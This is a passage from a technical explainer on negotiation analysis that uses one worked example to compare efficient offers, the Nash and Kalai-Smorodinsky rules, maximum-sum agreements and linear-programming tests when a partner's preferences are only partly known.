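Weighted sums can also approximate the frontier. When the feasible set is convex and values are linear, Papadimitriou and Yannakakis show that a limited number of weights is enough. For discrete offers, *Using Scalarizations for the Approximation of Multiobjective Optimization Problems* (2023) describes a weaker guarantee, which covers the convex hull and so relies on averages of offers. Nelson and Amstore would lose little by using weighted sums. The worst case among the 19 missing offers is offer 4 (15/96), which gives Amstore only 8 points, or 9%, more than offer 17 (37/88).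 But weighted sums can também miss an offer that matters more. If two parties had just three offers, worth 100/1, 45/45 and 1/100, the middle one would be efficient and many negotiators would choose it, but weighted sums would never find it because one of the extreme offers scores higher for every λ.

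## Which point on the frontier is best for a negotiator?

If each party could write the contract alone, Nelson would choose offer 70 and Amstore would choose offer 1. Both offers are efficient, but each is worth 0 points to the other party, so neither party would sign the other's favourite. A negotiator therefore needs a definition of "best" that takes the partner into account. The right definition depends on whether Nelson knows the least that Amstore will accept, has to guess it, or wants a point that both parties can regard as reasonable.

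### The best point when the partner's limit is known

Suppose Nelson's reservation value is 60 and Amstore's is 50. Both would then accept 14 of the 70 offers, and eight of those are efficient: offers 25 to 27 and 37 to 41.

A party's best point is the efficient offer that gives it the most among those the partner would accept. Nelson's is offer 41 (79/52). Offer 42 would give him one more point, but Amstore would reject it because it is worth only 45 to Amstore. Amstore's best point is offer 25 (60/76). A party can find its best point with the constraint method by using the partner's reservation value as the floor and breaking any tie in the partner's favour.

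The ideal point, (79, 76), combines the two parties' best values. No offer comes near its total of 155, since the highest total any offer reaches is 136. *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision* (Kıbrıs, 2008) describes a family of rules that choose the agreement closest to the ideal point. By straight-line distance, that is offer 38 (72/63), but rescaling one party's scores can change which offer is closest.

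While talks can continue, a partner may hold out for more than its reservation value. In *Multi-Issue Negotiation with Deadlines* (2011), the proposer chooses the package that is best for itself among those that give the partner a required level of utility. The analysis starts from the last round, where the proposer takes everything, and works backwards. Suppose Amstore could make a final offer after Nelson's, and would propose offer 25, worth 76 points to Amstore. If the delay would reduce that value by a fifth, Amstore would now refuse anything worth less than 60.8 points, and Nelson's best choice would move from offer 41 to offer 39.

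### One offer when the limit is unknown

Nelson usually won't know Amstore's reservation value. If he can make only one offer, he can choose the offer x with the highest expected gain:

(V_Nelson(x) − r_Nelson) × P(Amstore accepts x)

Here r_Nelson is his own reservation value. Suppose he thinks Amstore's reservation value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 40 and 70. An offer worth 61 to Amstore then has a (61 − 40)/30 = 70% chance of acceptance. The leading candidates compare as follows:

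| Offer | Nelson's gain | Value to Amstore | Chance of acceptance | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 2 | 72 | 100% | 2.0 |
| 37 | 8 | 64 | 80% | 6.4 |
| 38 | 12 | 63 | 77% | 9.2 |
| 39 | 15 | 61 | 70% | 10.5 |
| 40 | 17 | 57 | 57% | 9.6 |
| 41 | 19 | 52 | 40% | 7.6 |
| 42 | 20 | 45 | 17% | 3.3 |

Offer 39 is his best single offer. Offer 41, his best point when he knew Amstore's limit, is now too likely to fail.

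The answer also depends on Nelson's own alternative. Florijn, Yolum and Baarslag (2024), in *A Negotiator's Backup Plan*, illustrate this with two friends, Bo and Ace, who are choosing a restaurant. Bo can make one proposal:

| Proposal | Value to Bo | Chance Ace accepts | Expected value, no fallback | Expected value, fallback worth 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.32 |
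| Sushi | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Fast food | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.27 | 0.29 |

If Bo has nothing to fall back on, Bo should propose fast food. If Bo has a meal in the freezer worth 0.2, Bo should risk proposing sushi. (The last column includes the value of the fallback. Subtracting 0.2 from every entry gives the expected gains and leaves the ranking unchanged.) A better fallback also justifies a riskier offer for Nelson. With a reservation value of 0, his best offer would be offer 26, which Amstore is certain to accept. With a reservation value of 70, it would be offer 40.

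Nelson can always find an offer with the highest expected gain on the frontier, provided Amstore's chance of accepting depends only on the offer's value to Amstore and never falls as that value rises. Suppose offer x has the highest expected gain and offer y dominates it. Then y gives Nelson at least as large a gain, and Amstore is at least as likely to accept it. Expected gain is the product of these two, so y's is at least as high. Every inefficient offer on a finite list is dominated by an efficient one, so some efficient offer does at least as well as x. This holds whatever Nelson believes about Amstore's limit, so he can discard dominated offers before considering probabilities.

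### When acceptance depends on more than value

The proof fails if Amstore also cares how much Nelson gains. Suppose Amstore refuses any deal in which it gains less than Nelson does. With reservation values of 60 for Nelson and 50 for Amstore, offer 39 gives Nelson a gain of 15 and Amstore 11, while offer 44 gives them 3 and 4. Amstore would refuse offer 39 and accept offer 44, even though offer 39 is worth 7 points more to it. On the full list, Nelson could propose offer 38, which Amstore would accept because it gains 13 and Nelson gains 12. But if only offers 39 and 44 were available, Nelson's best choice would be offer 44, which offer 39 dominates. If Amstore's resentment were counted as part of its value, offer 39 would no longer dominate offer 44. But Amstore's value would then depend on Nelson's gains as well as on the contract terms, so Nelson would need a different preference model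 to find the frontier.

A party can also infer something about its partner from an offer. Offer 25 is worth 76 to Amstore, more than the highest reservation value Nelson thinks possible. Amstore might still refuse it, taking it as a sign that Nelson needs the job and will concede more. The chance of acceptance could then fall as the value to Amstore rises, and a less generous, dominated offer might do better.

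A negotiator who can make several offers also learns from each refusal. Florijn and colleagues build the best sequence of offers by repeatedly adding the one that raises expected value the most. They prove that this is optimal if each offer's chance of acceptance stays fixed throughout the negotiation. That condition fails in Nelson's case, because if Amstore refuses offer 41, its reservation value must be above 52, and the chance that it will accept offer 39 next drops from 70% to 50%. With fixed chances, Nelson's best two-offer plan appears to be offer 40 followed by offer 39. When he updates the chances after a refusal, the best plan is offer 41 followed by offer 39, with an expected gain of 12.1.

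Even this plan assumes that Amstore doesn't expect the second offer. If it did, it would reject offer 41 even with a reservation value of only 50, because waiting would bring it 61 points instead of 52.

Some automated negotiators guard against being read in this way. One tested in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) bargains over a price. It estimates the partner's current limit as the partner's last offer plus a fixed cushion, and finds the price with the highest expected value. It then offers the partner a slightly better price than that, varying the extra amount so that a partner who has watched many negotiations can't easily recognise it. It accepts the partner's offer if that is worth at least as much as the expected value of making its own.

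### From expected gains to the Nash rule

Nelson's uniform belief made the chance of acceptance proportional to Amstore's value above 40. By maximising his expected gain, he was therefore also maximising his own gain multiplied by Amstore's value above 40 (as long as acceptance was not already certain). If his belief started at Amstore's true reservation value, 50, he would be maximising the product of the two parties' gains:

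(V_Nelson(x) − r_Nelson) × (V_Amstore(x) − r_Amstore)

In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) proposed this rule for choosing an agreement jointly. It picks offer 39. The next table also shows scores for two other rules, which the rest of the section explains.

| Offer | Nelson/Amstore | Gains | Product of gains | Smaller share of possible gain | Sum of values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60/76 | 0 and 26 | 0 | 0% | 136 |
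| 26 | 62/72 | 2 and 22 | 44 | 11% | 134 |
| 27 | 64/67 | 4 and 17 | 68 | 21% | 131 |
| 37 | 68/64 | 8 and 14 | 112 | 42% | 132 |
| 38 | 72/63 | 12 and 13 | 156 | 50% | 135 |
| 39 | 75/61 | 15 and 11 | 165 | 42% | 136 |
| 40 | 77/57 | 17 and 7 | 119 | 27% | 134 |
| 41 | 79/52 | 19 and 2 | 38 | 8% | 131 |

The link with uniform beliefs goes back to Anbar and Kalai (1978). In their model, the two parties name their demands simultaneously, and each gets what it asked for if the demands are compatible. If each believes that the other's demand is uniformly distributed upwards from the no-deal value, both maximise the same product and their demands are compatible. *The Nash Bargaining Solution as Mutual Expected Utility Maximization* (Nakayama, 1988) extends this model.

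Other beliefs can lead to incompatible demands. If each party thinks the other's demand is equally likely to be anything from 40 to 70, Nelson would ask for the 75 points he gets from offer 39 and Amstore for the 76 it gets from offer 25, and no offer provides both. The economist Alvin Roth objected that such models lack a theory of where the beliefs come from. Nakayama replies with three conditions on the beliefs: they lead to an efficient outcome, they make that outcome the most probable of the efficient ones, and they don't change when the feasible set changes very slightly. Beliefs that meet all three lead to the Nash point. This only partly answers Roth, because the first condition assumes that two parties acting separately already hold beliefs that make their demands compatible.

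### Nash's axioms

Nash himself didn't start from beliefs about demands. He asked what properties a reasonable joint choice should have, and showed that only the product rule has all four of these:

- The choice is efficient.
- If exchanging the two parties' gains leaves the set of possibilities unchanged, both gain equally.
- Multiplying one party's utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant, doesn't change which agreement the rule picks.
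- If some offers disappear but the chosen one remains, it is still the choice. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The proof requires a convex feasible set, which Nash gets by letting the parties draw lots between offers. A lottery that gives them offer 39 with probability 13/15 and offer 25 with probability 2/15 is worth 73 to Nelson and 63 to Amstore. Both gain 13, and the product of their gains, 169, is higher than the 165 from offer 39.

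Dividing all gains by 13 puts this lottery at (1, 1). No offer or lottery has a total value above 136, so no pair of rescaled gains adds up to more than 2. The rescaled set therefore fits inside a larger, symmetric set whose upper edge is the line where the gains add up to 2. Efficiency and symmetry leave (1, 1) as the only choice in the larger set. The smaller set also contains (1, 1), so by independence the choice stays the same. Undoing the rescaling gives the lottery worth 73 and 63. The same argument works for any convex set, because if some rescaled pair added up to more than 2, some lottery between it and (1, 1) would have a product above 1, and (1, 1) would not have been the maximum.

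When the offers form a finite list and lotteries aren't allowed, the axioms don't always pick a single offer. For example, if one offer gives the two sides gains of 10 and 20 and the only other offer gives them 20 and 10, symmetry provides no reason to prefer either. Mariotti reports in *Fair Bargains* that suitably adapted axioms still single out the Nash rule if it can select every offer tied for the highest product of gains.

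Lotteries also require more from the scores, which must now reflect how each party feels about risk. In an example from Kıbrıs, the European Union and a candidate country negotiate a tariff t between 0 and 1 on the country's imports from the Union. If their utilities are 1 − t and t, the Nash rule sets the tariff at 1/2. If the country is risk-averse and its utility is √t, the tariff falls to 1/3. The country ranks the possible tariffs exactly as before, so the same ones are efficient, but the Nash rule now gives it a worse deal. (This gives a party a reason to hide its dislike of risk.)

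The most disputed axiom is independence. Suppose a price of 10.5 is ruled out. Amstore loses offers 25, 26 and 27, and its best possible score falls from 76 points to 65. The Nash rule still picks offer 39, even though losing those offers weakens Amstore's claim to a good deal. Nash defended the axiom by arguing that if two rational people agree that a bargain is fair, they should also be willing to agree not to pursue the others. His argument is persuasive when the parties set the other offers aside voluntarily, but less so when an outsider removes one party's best options.

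The axiom is easier to defend if the rule is meant to predict what bargainers will do. Kıbrıs describes a game in which two parties take turns proposing a division. As they become more patient, the game's equilibrium approaches the Nash point, even though neither party is trying to be fair. A weighted product can reflect unequal bargaining power. If Amstore's gain has twice the exponent of Nelson's, the choice moves from offer 39 to offer 38.

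### The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, keep efficiency, symmetry and invariance to scale but replace independence with individual monotonicity, which leads to a different rule. Individual monotonicity requires that a party not end up worse off when new possibilities appear and the partner's best attainable value stays the same.

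The Nash rule violates this condition. Suppose three contracts give two parties gains of 100 and 0, 0 and 100, or 75 and 75. The rule picks the last. If a fourth contract with gains of 100 and 70 becomes available, the rule picks that one instead, and the second party loses 5 points even though each party's highest possible gain is still 100.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule gives both parties the same fraction of their largest possible gain. On a graph, it selects the last feasible point on the straight line from the pair of reservation values to the ideal point. The axioms require this choice. When utilities are rescaled so that the reservation values are at (0, 0) and the ideal point is at (1, 1), the selected point gives both parties the same amount. Efficiency and symmetry therefore select it in the smaller, symmetric set spanned by that point, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Expanding to the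 full set leaves the ideal point unchanged, so by monotonicity neither party can lose. Because the point is efficient, neither can gain unless the other loses, so the solution remains the same.

With a finite list, there may be no offer on the line, so Sarabando and colleagues use a version that maximizes the smaller of the two fractions. Nelson can gain at most 19 points and Amstore at most 26. Offer 38 gives them 63% and 50% of these amounts. No other offer gives both parties at least half, so the rule selects offer 38. If the price of 10.5 is ruled out, Amstore's largest possible gain falls to 15 and the choice moves to offer 39. Unlike the Nash rule, this rule gives Amstore a worse result when its best options are removed. *An axiomatization of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* (Tanaka and Nagahisa, 2002) gives axioms that support the rule when the feasible set can be finite, including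 a weaker form of independence.

Most of the gap between offers 38 and 39 comes from the indivisible terms. If lotteries were available, the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule would give Nelson 72.3 and Amstore 63.7, each within one point of the Nash rule's 73 and 63.

Mariotti objects that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule can be unfair. In his example, it gives two parties gains of 0.78 and 0.69. Swapping these gains is also feasible, and someone who doesn't care which party is which should find the swap equally good. But a third agreement gives the parties 0.725 and 0.80, which is better for both than the swap. He proves that, among rules that don't depend on the scale of utilities, only the Nash rule always avoids this problem. His proof doesn't use independence, so it also supports the Nash rule as a principle of fairness.

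A defender of Kalai and Smorodinsky can reply that exchanging the gains makes sense only if a point is worth the same to both parties, which their rule doesn't require. Mariotti answers that such comparisons may be meaningful even when an arbitrator can't make them, so the arbitrator should choose a rule that would be fair on any scale. Someone who thinks the comparisons are meaningless has no reason to accept this, and for them the choice between the two rules depends on whether a party's lost opportunities should count.

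### The maximum-sum rule

The maximum-sum rule picks the offer with the highest total value. With Nelson's and Amstore's scores, offers 25 and 39 tie. Its purpose is to create as much value as possible, regardless of who receives it.

Maximising the sum of the gains can lead to a different agreement from maximising their product. In a barter example from Nash, the product is highest when Bill trades a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, so that Bill gains 12 and Jack 5. The ball is worth 2 to Bill and 1 to Jack. If Bill kept it, the gains would be 14 and 4, which would raise the sum from 17 to 18 but lower the product from 60 to 56.

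The main objection to the maximum-sum rule is that it requires both parties' utilities to be on a common scale. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, which use utilities as numbers with no meaning of their own, from the maximum-sum rule, which uses them as real amounts, such as willingness to pay. The maximum-sum rule also leaves out reservation values. If Nelson's scores were doubled, offers 53 and 54 would have the highest sum, but Amstore would refuse both.

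Both problems have partial remedies. The parties can restrict the rule to offers that both would accept. They can also divide each party's gain by its largest possible gain before adding, which removes the effect of scale and breaks the tie in favour of offer 39. But this treats the two largest possible gains as equally important, which is a judgement about fairness.

The rule is easiest to justify when the parties can pay each other in money that both value at a constant rate. Suppose each point were worth the same sum of money to Nelson and Amstore, and they could make a separate payment on top of the contract. (The contract price can't serve as this payment, because changing it doesn't raise one party's score by as much as it lowers the other's.) They could sign offer 39, with gains of 15 and 11, and have Nelson pay Amstore the equivalent of 2 points, or sign offer 25 and have Amstore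 pay Nelson the equivalent of 13. Either way, each would gain 13 points, as under both the Nash and the Kalai-Smorodinsky rules, and the sum would be as large as possible.

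## Which offers can be ruled out when the partner's preferences are only partly known?

Finding the frontier and Nelson's best point required Amstore's scores. In a real negotiation, Nelson would know his own scores and, at best, some limits on Amstore's, often inferred from its earlier offers. He might know that price matters most to Amstore, or that it prefers one offer to another. He can't compute the frontier from these limits alone, but he can discard any offer that would be inefficient under every set of preferences they allow.

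### Admissible weights

Amstore's weights on price, design and time are p, d and t. They sum to 1, so every possible set of weights is a point in a triangle. At each corner, Amstore cares about only one issue. Anything Nelson learns about these weights rules out part of the triangle. For example, if he learns that price matters to Amstore at least as much as time, he can remove the side of the line p = t where t is greater than p.

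A preference between two offers also makes a straight cut, provided Nelson knows how Amstore values the levels within each issue. Suppose Amstore prefers offer 8 (a price of 10, the basic design and 20 days) to offer 17 (10.5, improved, 22 days). Then

p + t > 0.857p + d + 0.9t

which simplifies to d < 0.143p + 0.1t. If a party calls two offers about equally good, Sarabando and colleagues require their values to differ by no more than a small tolerance, which makes two parallel cuts.

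The weights that remain after all the cuts form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. If no weights remain, no additive value function fits everything Nelson believes about Amstore, so either one of his beliefs is wrong or Amstore's preferences aren't additive.

An offer is definitely dominated if the same alternative offer dominates it under all admissible preferences. It is possibly efficient if it is efficient under at least one admissible set of preferences. Nelson can safely discard definitely dominated offers but has to keep possibly efficient ones.

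### Testing one offer against another

Offer 39 (11, basic, 23 days) is worth 12 points more to Nelson than offer 44 (11.5, improved, 21 days). Whether it dominates offer 44 depends on Amstore, whose gain from the switch is

0.286p − d − 0.15t

Suppose Nelson knows only that price matters most to Amstore and design least. The admissible weights then form a smaller triangle. If he also learns that the price weight is at least 0.6 and the design weight at most 0.1, they form a region with four corners. Amstore's gain at each corner, in points out of 100, is:

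| What Nelson knows | Price | Design | Time | Amstore's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the order of the weights | 1 | 0 | 0 | +28.6 |
| | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | +6.8 |
| | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | −28.8 |
| Price at least 0.6 and design at most 0.1 as well | 1 | 0 | 0 | +28.6 |
| | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 | +11.1 |
| | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | +11.4 |
| | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | +2.6 |

The order of the weights alone doesn't show that offer 39 dominates offer 44, because Amstore would much prefer offer 44 if it cared equally about all three issues. With the two extra limits, Amstore's gain from getting offer 39 instead of offer 44 is positive at every corner, so offer 39 definitely dominates. Nelson needs both limits to conclude this. With only the first, the weights could be 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and Amstore would lose 5.9 points. With only the second, they could be 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45, and it would lose 3.9.

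Checking the corners is enough because the gain is linear in the weights. Any point in a polytope is a weighted average of its corners, and the gain there is the same average of the gains at the corners. If the gain is positive at every corner, it is therefore positive throughout the polytope. For example, Amstore's true weights of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 lie halfway between the last two corners in the table, and its true gain of 7 points is halfway between their gains of 11.4 and 2.6.

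With many issues there are too many corners to list. Ten issues with an upper and a lower limit on each weight can produce 1,260 of them. A linear programme, a standard method for maximising a linear quantity under linear limits, finds the extreme value without listing the corners:

maximise V(44) − V(39) subject to the weights being admissible

The maximum is −2.6 points. Because this is below zero, offer 39 is better than offer 44 under all admissible weights. A mediator who is unsure about both parties' preferences solves one such programme for each party. If both maxima are negative, offer 39 definitely dominates offer 44.

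When Nelson runs the test on the whole list, the four limits rule out 26 of the 70 offers. Of these, 21 combine the improved design with a price of 11 or more, and each is worse for both parties than the basic design at the next lower price with the same completion time. The other five are offers 36, 50, 64, 65 and 66. Each of the remaining 44 offers is efficient under some admissible weights. They are the 31 offers on the true frontier and 13 others, such as offer 28 (10.5, basic, 26 days), which would be efficient if Amstore cared almost only about price.

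### Offers that no single rival eliminates

In that example the test found every offer that Nelson could discard. It can also miss some. Suppose two Amstore managers have different priorities, and Nelson knows only that the company's weights will be some compromise between theirs. He compares offer 44 with offer 27 (10.5, basic, 25 days) and offer 37 (11, basic, 21 days), both of which he prefers to it:

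| Amstore's weights | Price | Design | Time | Gain from offer 27 | Gain from offer 37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First manager's | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | +7.0 | −5.0 |
| Halfway between | 0.625 | 0.175 | 0.20 | +1.8 | +0.4 |
| Second manager's | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.35 | −3.5 | +5.7 |

Offer 27 dominates offer 44 if the company leans towards the first manager, and offer 37 dominates it if the company leans towards the second. Near the middle, both do. Offer 44 is therefore inefficient under all admissible weights. But no single offer dominates it under all of them, so a test that compares two offers at a time would not rule it out.

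Nelson can catch such cases by averaging the gains from the two rival offers. The average is +1.0 at the first manager's weights and +1.1 at the second's, so it is positive everywhere in between, and at least one of the two gains must be positive at any of these weights. More directly, he can list all the offers that are at least as good for him as offer 44 and use a single linear programme to look for admissible weights under which Amstore prefers none of them to offer 44. If no such weights exist, he can discard offer 44.

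The problem is harder for a mediator who is unsure about both parties' preferences. To show that an offer might be efficient, the mediator must find preferences under which, for each of the 69 rival offers, either Nelson or Amstore would object to switching to it. The party that objects can differ from one rival offer to the next, and ordinary linear programming can't handle these either-or choices.

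*Pareto Optimal Allocation under Uncertain Preferences* (Aziz, Biró and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which three people each receive one of three items, a, b and c. Person 1 likes either a or c best and always ranks b second. Person 2 likes either b or c best and always ranks a second. Person 3 ranks them b, c, a. If person 1 gets b, person 2 gets a and person 3 gets c, everyone gets their second choice, whichever of these rankings are correct.

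This allocation can't be efficient. Everyone would rather have an item that someone else holds, so if each person points to the holder of their favourite, some of them must form a circle, and the people in that circle can trade. But the right trade depends on their preferences, and no single reallocation is an improvement in every case. If person 1 likes a best and person 2 likes b best, they should swap. If person 1 likes c best, persons 1 and 3 should swap. If person 1 likes a best and person 2 likes c best, all three should trade.

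Aziz and colleagues turn this into a fast test for cases where each person's preferences are uncertain independently of the others'. The test repeatedly removes a person who might be holding their favourite of the remaining items, together with that item. If everyone can be removed, the allocation is possibly efficient. If the process stops before then, the allocation is inefficient under all admissible preferences.

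It is easier to check whether an offer is efficient under *all* admissible preferences, because each alternative offer can then be checked separately. If the limits on Nelson's preferences are separate from those on Amstore's, an alternative could make the offer inefficient only if it might be better for Nelson and might also be better for Amstore. Checking this takes two linear programmes per alternative, one for each party.

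### Limits on a trade-off rate

When issues are divisible, limits on the partner's preferences can still confine the efficient contracts to a region, even though the possible offers can't be listed and eliminated one by one. Kersten and Noronha show this with a union and management bargaining over salary and the number of widgets required for a bonus. The union's analyst knows the union's value function but not management's. He assumes only that each widget added to the requirement is worth between 30 cents and $3 of salary to management.

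Away from the edge of the feasible set, a contract is efficient only if management's rate equals the union's, which is 3.902/(5.596 − w)² dollars per widget at a threshold of w thousand widgets. The union's rate is 30 cents at a threshold of just under 2,000 widgets and $3 at about 4,450. Because management's rate is between 30 cents and $3, all efficient contracts away from the edge have thresholds between those two, whatever the salary. Kersten and Noronha call this band the region of possibly efficient compromises.

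The union is considering an offer of $5,200 with a threshold of 1,800, which lies outside the region. At that point, raising the threshold by one widget costs the union 27 cents and is worth at least 30 cents to management. A contract with a threshold of 1,900 and a salary of $5,229 dominates the offer because it is better for both sides at every admissible rate. The union needs $27.81 to make up for the extra 100 widgets and gets $29, while management pays $29 for an increase worth at least $30 to it.

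The union makes the offer anyway. Its senior negotiator argues that the offer shows willingness to concede and leaves room to move later to a contract that management likes better and the union likes just as much. His argument is reasonable, because an inefficient opening offer does no harm unless the parties sign it.

A contract inside the region may still be inefficient. The parties settle on $4,700 with a threshold of 3,300. An extra widget costs the union 74 cents at that point, so the contract is efficient only if management's rate is also 74 cents. The analyst considers contracts near the edges of the region less likely to be efficient because they require extreme rates. That is a sensible guess, but it depends on his view that the limits are cautious, not on the limits alone. Better information about management's rate would help more. If he could narrow the rate to between 50 cents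 and $1, the region would shrink to thresholds between about 2,800 and 3,620.

### Three ways for a mediator to use the limits

Sarabando and colleagues compare three ways for a mediator who knows both parties' preferences only within limits to suggest a better agreement to Nelson and Amstore. The mediator knows the 70 offers and has watched the parties exchange proposals until they settled on offer 44. Each party has also named two pairs of offers that it finds about equally good. The researchers know the true scores, so they can check the mediator's conclusions.

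- The extreme parameters approach uses linear programmes like those above. It reports only what holds under all admissible preferences or under at least one set.
- The central parameters approach picks one set of preferences from the middle of the polytope and treats it as the truth.
- The domains approach draws 5,000 random sets of admissible preferences and counts the share in which a statement holds. The share can be read as a probability if all admissible preferences are equally likely.

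Suppose first that the mediator knows how each party values the levels within each issue, and only the weights are uncertain. The extreme parameters approach then finds one offer, offer 39, that is definitely better than offer 44 for both parties. Readers can confirm this by hand using the limits listed in *Approaches to suggest potential agreements* (Sarabando, Dias and Vetschera, 2009). These limits are based on the assumption that each party prefers its earlier proposals to its later ones.

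Nelson proposed offer 42 before offer 46, so his weights satisfy −0.25p + d + 0.25t > 0. His gain from switching from offer 44 to offer 39 is −0.25p + d + 0.35t, which is at least as large. Amstore proposed offer 8 before offer 17, so its own weights satisfy d < 0.143p + 0.1t. It also proposed offer 20 before offer 31, so t < 0.39p. Its gain from the same switch, 0.286p − d − 0.15t, is therefore more than 0.143p − 0.25t, which is more than 0.045p. The mediator can tell from these three facts about the parties' preferences that both gain from the switch.

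The approach leaves 21 offers that might be better than offer 44 for both parties. Comparing these with possible rivals removes six of them. For instance, offer 23 definitely dominates offers 13 and 14, and offer 38 definitely dominates offer 34. Each of the remaining 15 could have the highest total value under some admissible weights, so the approach doesn't identify a single best offer.

The central parameters approach always gives a definite answer, but the answer depends on how the centre is defined. One method chooses the weights that satisfy the parties' known preferences by the widest margin. These weights make offers 38 to 41 appear better than offer 44 for both parties, with offer 39 having the highest total. Offer 39 is the right recommendation, but the method wrongly includes offer 41, which would give Amstore 52 points instead of 54, and leaves out offers 27, 28 and 37, which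 are real improvements. The other method averages the randomly drawn weights. It recommends offer 25, which Nelson would refuse because it gives him 60 points instead of 63. If the mediator adds this refusal as a new limit and recalculates, the recommendation changes to offer 39.

The next table gives the shares from the domains approach for the most relevant offers. In each cell, the first figure is for known value functions and the second for unknown ones.

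| Offer | True values (Nelson/Amstore) | Better than offer 44 for both | Efficient | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 60/76 | 59%, 55% | 100%, 96% | 59%, 12% |
| 26 | 62/72 | 70%, 72% | 100%, 96% | 3%, 22% |
| 27 | 64/67 | 83%, 82% | 97%, 91% | 0%, 26% |
| 28 | 65/60 | 86%, 81% | 0%, 66% | 0%, 4% |
| 37 | 68/64 | 85%, 64% | 56%, 32% | 0%, 6% |
| 38 | 72/63 | 100%, 79% | 100%, 45% | 0%, 6% |
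| 39 | 75/61 | 100%, 80% | 100%, 63% | 38%, 6% |
| 40 | 77/57 | 100%, 70% | 100%, 79% | 0%, 4% |
| 41 | 79/52 | 65%, 51% | 100%, 87% | 0%, 3% |

When the value functions are known, offer 25 is the most likely to have the highest total, but there is a 41% chance that one of the parties would reject it. Offer 39 is the second most likely and is safe from rejection, so the mediator should propose it. All three approaches can lead to the same good recommendation.

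Shares of 0% and 100% in the draws do not rule out exceptions, so a mediator who wants certainty has to solve the linear programmes. Offers 38 and 40 were better than offer 44 for both parties in all 5,000 draws, but solving the linear programmes gives admissible weights under which one party would prefer offer 44. Offer 28 was not efficient in any draw, but it is efficient when Amstore's weights are 0.82, 0.02 and 0.16, which are admissible, and Nelson's are its true ones.

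The exact probability that an agreement is efficient is usually impractical to compute. Aziz and colleagues study five ways of describing uncertain preferences in problems where each person gets one item. In four of them, calculating the probability that an allocation is efficient is #P-complete, which means it is as hard as counting all the solutions to a puzzle for which even finding one may be difficult. Checking whether the probability is zero or one is easy in all five. Finding an allocation that is certain to be efficient, or showing that there is none, is NP-complete.

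### When the value functions are unknown too

The mediator may also not know how the parties value the levels within an issue. Each party's total then includes unknown weights multiplied by unknown values, so linear programming can't be used directly. Sarabando and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each product as a single unknown. For example, they use one number for what a price of 11 contributes to Nelson's total, instead of a weight and a value. Each party then has 11 unknowns instead of three, and all the limits are still linear.

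They also limit the shape of each value function by assuming that each successive improvement adds no more value than the one before. A straight line is then the lower limit, and a steep curve that soon levels off is the upper one. Nelson's true value for a price of 11 is 0.67, but these limits allow anything from 0.50 to 0.99.

These limits are so loose that the linear programmes establish very little. No offer is definitely better than offer 44 for both parties, and 25 offers remain possible improvements. The 2012 article gives 15 in its text, but its detailed results and the 2009 working paper both give 25. Comparing those 25 with competing offers eliminates none of them.

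The other approaches still make recommendations, but less reliable ones. The central parameters approach first suggests offer 24, which gives Nelson only 57 points. It also labels offer 38 inefficient and offer 28 efficient, when the reverse is true. After the mediator adds Nelson's refusals of offers 24 and 26, only offer 38 still appears better for both parties, which is correct. In the domains approach, offers 27 and 26 are the most likely to have the highest total. Offer 27 is an improvement on offer 44, but Nelson would refuse offer 26. Offer 39, the best choice when the value functions were known, has only a 6% chance of having the highest total.

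Sarabando and colleagues got worse results in the working paper when they simplified the problem by assuming that all the value functions are straight lines than when they left the shapes open. With straight lines, one version of the central parameters approach recommended offer 50 (11.5, basic, 20 days), which is inefficient and gives Amstore 9 points less than offer 44. Nelson and Amstore both value the middle levels of price and time more than a straight line implies, so the assumption undervalues offers with middling terms, such as offer 39, and favours offers with at least one extreme term.

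Treating products as single unknowns also helps when issues interact. A buyer for whom two items partly replace each other might value an offer at 7x₁ + 5x₂ − 5x₁x₂. If the three coefficients are unknown, the difference in value between any two offers is still linear in them, so the same test works. The difficulty is the number of unknowns, since 50 yes-or-no issues have 50 separate coefficients and 1,225 more for pairs. Robu and Klein represent such preferences as a graph that links interacting issues, sometimes more than two at a time. A mediator who knows which links are missing can set the corresponding coefficients to zero, which removes most of the unknowns.

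### How true information can mislead

Additional true information can make an estimate worse. Suppose the mediator knows that Amstore's time weight is 0.2 and that its design weight is between 0 and 0.24. Offer 39 is then better for Amstore than offer 44 if the design weight is below 0.154. The true design weight is 0.1, so offer 39 is better.

| Admissible design weights | Middle of the range | Amstore's gain at the middle | Share of the range where offer 39 is better |
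|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.24 | 0.12 | +4.4 | 64% |
| 0.09 to 0.24 | 0.165 | −1.4 | 43% |

At first, the central weight and the share both correctly identify offer 39 as better. The mediator then learns that the design weight is at least 0.09. This is true, but it rules out only weights at which offer 39 was better. The middle of the remaining range is now above 0.154, where offer 44 is better, so both methods wrongly identify offer 44. The extreme parameters approach avoids this error because, both before and after the new information, it shows only that offer 39 might be better.

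Sarabando and colleagues describe this kind of reversal in general terms. It is most likely when the true preferences lie close both to the new limit and to the point where the answer changes. A new limit lies close to the true preferences when a party has compared two offers it finds almost equally good. If the mediator asks only for easier comparisons, the range of admissible preferences stays too wide to be useful.

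Something similar happened in the working paper when the researchers assumed straight-line value functions. Using only the exchange of proposals, they averaged the randomly drawn weights and correctly identified offer 39 as having the highest total and offer 38 as giving the parties the most equal shares of their possible gains over offer 44. When they added the parties' four true statements about equally good offers, the answers wrongly changed to offers 27 and 37. Both offers are still better than offer 44 for both parties, so the parties would have lost only part of the possible gain by following the new advice.

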